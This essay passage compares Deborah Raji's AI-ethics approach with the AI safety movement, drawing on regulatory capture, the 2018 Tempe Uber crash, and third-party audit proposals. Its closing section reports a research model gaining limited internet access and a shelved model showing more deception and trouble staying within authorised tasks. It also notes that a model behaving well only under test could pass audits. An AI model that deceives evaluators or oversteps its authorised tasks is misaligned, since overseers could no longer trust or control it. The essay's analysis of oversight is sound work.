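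Häggström, a mathematician whose sympathies are mostly with the safety movement, explains why the effect could go either way. If there is a fixed amount of attention for the dangers of AI, then whatever one community gains the other loses. But alarm about extinction might also make people more interested in the dangers of AI generally, and some of that interest could reach the ethics community. He cites an experiment by Friedrich in which people who first read about AI safety concerns became more supportive of tackling ethical ones. He thinks critics have been far too certain that the warnings do damage, though he doesn't consider any of this conclusive.

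When Häggström began his essay, he also expected to find each side telling the other to be quiet, but nearly all such demands came from AI ethicists. Raji's remark about money may partly explain this, since people with less money have more reason to worry about competition. Häggström would like the two communities to join forces against those who want AI developed as fast as possible. He concedes that the heads of the leading laboratories make this harder, because they give "at least lip service" to safety but race ahead anyway.

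### What the law has done

Gebru, more than Raji, has charged that the warnings help the industry get favourable laws. In an October 2026 interview, *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (Goodman, 2026), Gebru says that "what is actually happening is regulatory capture", in which companies gain control of the rules meant to restrain them. She says Musk, Altman and Amodei advertise their systems as "superintelligent" instead of discussing how unreliable they are, and lobby for "self-regulation" to avoid liability under existing laws.

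She had a recent example. Two days earlier, President Trump and executives including Musk, Zuckerberg and Amodei had signed voluntary safety standards at the White House. This fits her description of what companies want, but it is less clear that extinction warnings got it for them. At the signing, Trump talked about America's lead in AI and keeping it, which would be reason enough for a president to avoid binding rules. A voluntary standard also doesn't by itself remove anyone's right to sue, so Gebru would need to show that it led courts or regulators to treat the companies more leniently.

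The same government had treated Anthropic much more harshly in June. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort users by nationality in real time, so it shut the models down for everyone (Cody 2026, *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*). Officials lifted the controls nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to further safeguards. Brian Egan, a former State Department legal adviser, described the controls as "unprecedented" in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model* (Ruwitch and Simon 2026) reports that while the controls were still partly in force, the government was deciding which companies could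 use Anthropic's models, and OpenAI had agreed to let it screen the users of a new model too.

A company that had captured its regulator would not expect to lose its best products for most of a month. But the loss doesn't show that extinction warnings lead to restriction, either. Explaining the restriction, a senior official told Fox Business that Anthropic had damaged the government's trust through its "recklessness" in dealing with vulnerabilities, as Lawrence (2026) reports in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. That is a complaint about how a company handled faults in a released product, the kind Raji thinks governments should be making.

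Capture could still come later, through licensing. If companies need the government's permission to release a model, the largest can afford the lawyers and testing, but a small competitor may not be able to. Conner (2026) argues in *The Many Open Questions* that the United States now has such a system in practice. In October the administration still hadn't published the framework behind it, and it was unclear which models the framework covered or even who was allowed to read it. Outsiders can't judge whether the rules favour the big companies without seeing them, and that secrecy would worry an auditor whatever the rules were.

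## What does Raji want AI safety to mean, and would it cover extreme risks?

Raji set out her own idea of AI safety in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024), a short workshop paper she wrote with Roel Dobbe, a colleague at the AI Now Institute. The paper went online in January 2024, but they probably wrote it in 2020, before the warnings of 2023. Its newest references are preprints from January 2020, and Raji left AI Now for Mozilla that year.

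They were answering a 2016 paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, and five co-authors. Amodei and his co-authors wanted to turn a general worry about AI accidents into problems that engineers could work on. By an accident they meant a case where a designer had a task in mind but the system "produced harmful and unexpected results". Raji and Dobbe took three of their five problems and looked for real cases of each:

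- Safe exploration means keeping a system from doing harm while it is still learning.
- Avoiding side effects means getting a job done without damaging things that the instructions never mentioned.
- Scalable oversight means supervising a system when checking its work properly costs too much to do often.

They left out reward hacking, where a system earns a high score in a way its designers didn't intend. The omission is significant because reward hacking is more closely related to the fear of losing control of AI than the other problems are.

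### The crash in Tempe

Raji and Dobbe's main example for safe exploration is a crash in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. Uber was testing its driving software in a Volvo SUV, with one employee at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The SUV killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night, away from any crosswalk.

The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained the SUV's data from Uber. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) includes a record of the last seconds:

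| Seconds before impact | What the driving software did |
| --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Detected the woman and labelled her a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switched between "vehicle" and "other", and predicted that she would stay still or travel along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Labelled her a bicycle |
| 1.5 | Labelled her "other", partly in the SUV's path, and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Recognised an emergency and held off braking for one second |
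| 0.2 | Sounded an alarm and planned to slow down gradually |

Each time the software changed its label for her, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it couldn't detect that she was walking across the road. Uber had not planned for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although its operators told investigators that they met them routinely. Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. By the end of that second the SUV could no longer stop in time, and Uber had designed it not to brake hard when braking could only soften a collision.

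Volvo's emergency braking might have saved her. Volvo simulated 20 versions of her movements, and its system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. But Uber had turned that system off during automated driving, partly because its radar and Volvo's could interfere with each other.

That left the operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and up again about one second before it. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. Its investigators pointed out that people are very bad at watching a machine that rarely fails.

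Uber could check for this because a camera in each test vehicle recorded the operator, but managers rarely watched the recordings, and usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. Even so, these checks caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018, so Uber knew it had a problem. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash. Uber also had no safety department, and about five months before the crash it had removed the second employee from each vehicle so that it could run more vehicles.

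Raji and Dobbe write that the NTSB declared Uber's "inadequate safety culture" the official cause of the crash, but the board named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision and failure to deal with inattentive operators as contributing factors, and blamed the company's safety culture for all three. The board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, came closer to Raji and Dobbe's reading. The Express Tribune's *Uber, distracted backup driver cited by NTSB in fatal self-driving crash* quotes him calling the collision "the last link of a long chain" of decisions by an organisation that had not put safety first.

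They also go too far in concluding that the main cause was how people dealt with the safety features rather than how the features worked. Uber later simulated the crash with revised software, which recognised the woman 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. Better software would have saved her, and an attentive operator probably would have too. The case is good evidence for a sociotechnical approach, which studies a technology together with the people, organisations and rules around it, but that approach has to include the software.

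Raji and Dobbe treat a fatal Tesla crash in Florida in 2016 similarly. Tesla's Autopilot couldn't distinguish the white side of a truck from the sky. AI safety researchers study how to make sure that a person can always interrupt a system. The driver could have interrupted Autopilot at any moment, but that didn't help, because the driver had come to rely on it too much and wasn't ready to step in.

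### Netflix, Watson and three lessons

Raji and Dobbe illustrate side effects with a lawsuit over the Netflix Prize, a contest to improve the company's film recommendations that exposed subscribers' private viewing records. They argue that side effects are sometimes foreseen. A company may know that its system will hurt people and go ahead because those people have little power over it. Netflix's subscribers could sue because American law protects video records unusually well, but people worried about screen addiction have had much less legal leverage. Other harms come from building the system, for example when companies pay workers badly to label graphic material. A researcher who studies only the finished system would miss these harms.

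Their example for scalable oversight is IBM's Watson, the cancer tool that the MD Anderson centre abandoned. Privacy law prevented the use of patient records, so Watson drew on medical guidelines and journal articles. When a new drug worked dramatically well, doctors changed the lung cancer guidelines based on results that included only four lung cancer patients. Four cases were too few to change Watson's recommendations. Raji and Dobbe suggest that this helped to end the MD Anderson programme, but the dates don't fit, because Raji and Dobbe place the drug in 2018 and cite a 2017 article for the programme's end.

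They drew three lessons from these cases. Safety researchers should study the mistakes people make when they build, test and maintain systems, as well as flaws in a system's theoretical design. Researchers should also check their ideas of danger against real cases, because a speculative model can misrepresent the problem. And the people a system affects should have a say in what counts as safe, so that the decision isn't left to "a small group of developers and entrepreneurs".

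Newer evidence tentatively supports the first lesson. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) classified 1,331 reported AI incidents involving children. Harm appeared most often alongside misuse, poor governance or an unsuitable setting, rather than a defect in the model. At one American school, for instance, a weapons detector mistook a bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed a student. This ordinary error became serious because nobody had to confirm the alarm before the police responded. Jiao and colleagues call their findings about causes provisional because their coders agreed only moderately and public reports often leave out technical details.

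### What she would require

The public knows what happened in Tempe because a federal agency could study Uber's logs and recordings and interview its staff. In *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, Pittaras and McGregor (2022) point out that AI, unlike aviation, has no mandatory incident reporting, and that outsiders seldom know exactly why a system failed. When they classified 41 incidents by the system's goal, its technology and the technical cause of failure, they had to mark about half of their labels as "potential" rather than known. The danger AI might pose to the human species motivated their work, so critics of the safety movement aren't the only people interested in past failures.

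Raji proposes third-party audits with legal backing. In *Outsider Oversight* (2022), Raji, Xu and colleagues compared 13 audit schemes from other fields, including organic food, company accounts and nursing homes, and reviewed research on what makes audits reliable. They complained that most proposals for AI relied on audits that the audited company commissions, pays for and controls.

There is good evidence that this arrangement weakens audits. In a two-year randomised trial, environmental auditors were more accurate when their pay came from a common fund instead of the firm they audited. Car owners who can choose their inspector tend to choose a lenient one. Raji and her co-authors therefore wanted a regulator or accreditation body to choose AI auditors, or a central fund to pay them. They also wanted an oversight board that could discipline bad auditors, like the one Congress created for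 financial auditors after the Enron scandal.

They considered lack of access the biggest weakness in AI auditing. When the hiring company HireVue commissioned an audit, the auditors reviewed the documentation for just one of its assessments and did not independently evaluate its data or models. Companies often say they have to protect trade secrets, but every scheme in the comparison gave auditors some access to confidential information. A company could also let auditors test a model without giving them a copy.

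Auditors also need legal protection. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter to New York University researchers who were studying how it delivers adverts. Raji and colleagues proposed professional standards that would limit auditors' liability. Auditors who sold a company's information to a competitor would lose their credentials.

They also recommended a national system where anyone could report harm from an algorithm, like the one American regulators use for drug side effects. Regulators could use the reports to decide whom to audit, and the audit results to set penalties. A register would make at least a summary of each result available, and auditors would return to check whether the company had fixed the problem. Repeated audits revealed that Facebook was still discriminating in job and housing adverts after it had said it would stop.

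Two years later Raji and her co-authors examined what AI audits achieve in practice. For *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024), they collected 341 academic studies from 2018 to 2022 and looked at audits by journalists, campaigners, governments, law firms, consultancies and companies. They concluded that only some audits lead to accountability. They gave no success rate, because an audit's effects are hard to measure and may take years to appear. But among academic audits of products, models and algorithms, 32.5% of the abstracts mentioned some form of bias and only 14% mentioned accountability.

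The academic audits with the most visible effects publicly named a company, and journalists, activists or regulators then took them up. Outside universities, the legal nonprofit Foxglove helped get the British government's exam-grading algorithm reversed. Audits can also make things worse. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) repeats Birhane and colleagues' warning about "audit-washing", in which a powerful company uses an audit to appear accountable when it isn't. *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2024), which Raji also co-wrote, calls real accountability from audits "far from a given reality" without investment in tools and shared standards.

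### A disaster that nobody can learn from

Raji has worked on extreme risks alongside people who take them very seriously. She was in the writing group for the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), an interim review that Yoshua Bengio chaired for governments, and for the first full edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). Both cover loss of control as well as bias and unreliable products. Her participation doesn't show that she shares Bengio's fears, because both reports carry a disclaimer that they don't represent any particular writer's views, and the contributors said they still disagreed on major questions.

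Extinction is a hard case for her approach. If researchers find out which dangers are real by studying what has already gone wrong, they can't find out about a disaster that nobody survives, or one after which people can no longer correct the system. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, repeat a saying from aviation that "checklists are written in blood". Uber did learn from Tempe, but only after a woman had died there. It then put a second employee back in each vehicle, began monitoring operators in real time and let the software brake hard in an emergency.

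Kroll and colleagues nevertheless give the best reply to the objection. Citing Raji and Dobbe, they argue that before famous disasters, such as the explosion of the space shuttle *Challenger*, people knew about the hazards and their organisations failed to act. The same was true at Uber, where an auditor in February 2018 could have discovered the unwatched recordings, the missing safety department and the disabled braking system before anyone died. If weaknesses like these would also let a much more dangerous AI system go wrong, fixing them now would reduce extreme risks, even if the people fixing them never think about extinction.

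This reply works well for dangers that an organisation knows about and ignores. But hindsight makes such dangers look easier to spot than they were. After a disaster, investigators can usually find someone who gave a warning, but that warning may have been one of hundreds.

The reply is much weaker for a danger that nobody knows how to detect. Anyone watching the road in Tempe could have seen the woman, but an AI model that behaved well only during tests could pass a careful, independent audit. Auditors also need a standard to test against. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji and her co-authors advised them to ask narrow questions based on existing law, such as whether an advertising platform violates the Fair Housing Act, but there is no comparably settled rule for loss of control. Working out what to look for requires some of the speculative theory that Raji and Dobbe distrust.

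Kroll and colleagues reject questions about risk from "hypothetical future inventions", especially when those questions draw attention away from real systems. Their history of disasters doesn't support this position. It shows that organisations ignore known hazards, which is no reason to stop looking for unknown ones. They don't fully agree with Raji either, since they count model-focused audits among the "rituals" that nobody has shown to make systems safer.

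### Three cases from 2026

Events at OpenAI and Anthropic in autumn 2026 test both arguments. On 20 September, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that the pause had ended on 1 October. It now trains such models without live internet access and can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

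The reply depends on warning incidents like this one. Limited internet access is far less serious than an irreversible loss of control, and OpenAI changed its procedures without waiting for something worse. But this account comes from OpenAI itself, whereas after the Tempe crash a federal agency published its own findings about what the software and the company had done. Raji's proposals would make that kind of outside scrutiny normal for AI.

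The same month, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of its standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the problems included more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

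This case favours the safety movement's approach. The movement's researchers had worried about deceptive AI in theory long before they could test for it. A database of past injuries would not have revealed a problem in a model that the public had never used. The tests also fit Raji and Dobbe's second lesson, because they checked a theoretical worry against a real system. OpenAI acted on what it found, whereas Uber's managers rarely looked at their recordings. But a company that sets its own standard can lower it when a competitor is about to release something better.

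The independent evaluator METR came closer to the kind of audit Raji wants. With access to Anthropic's internal data, it estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. In a separate review, METR said Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. The correction matters for extreme risks because faster progress leaves people less time to find and fix problems.

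The public can check very little of this. METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. That may be a good reason for secrecy, and Raji and her co-authors had accepted in 2022 that some audit results should be published only in summary, with fuller access for regulators. But they wanted a register of results partly to stop companies from controlling what auditors publish, and here Anthropic decided what the public could read.
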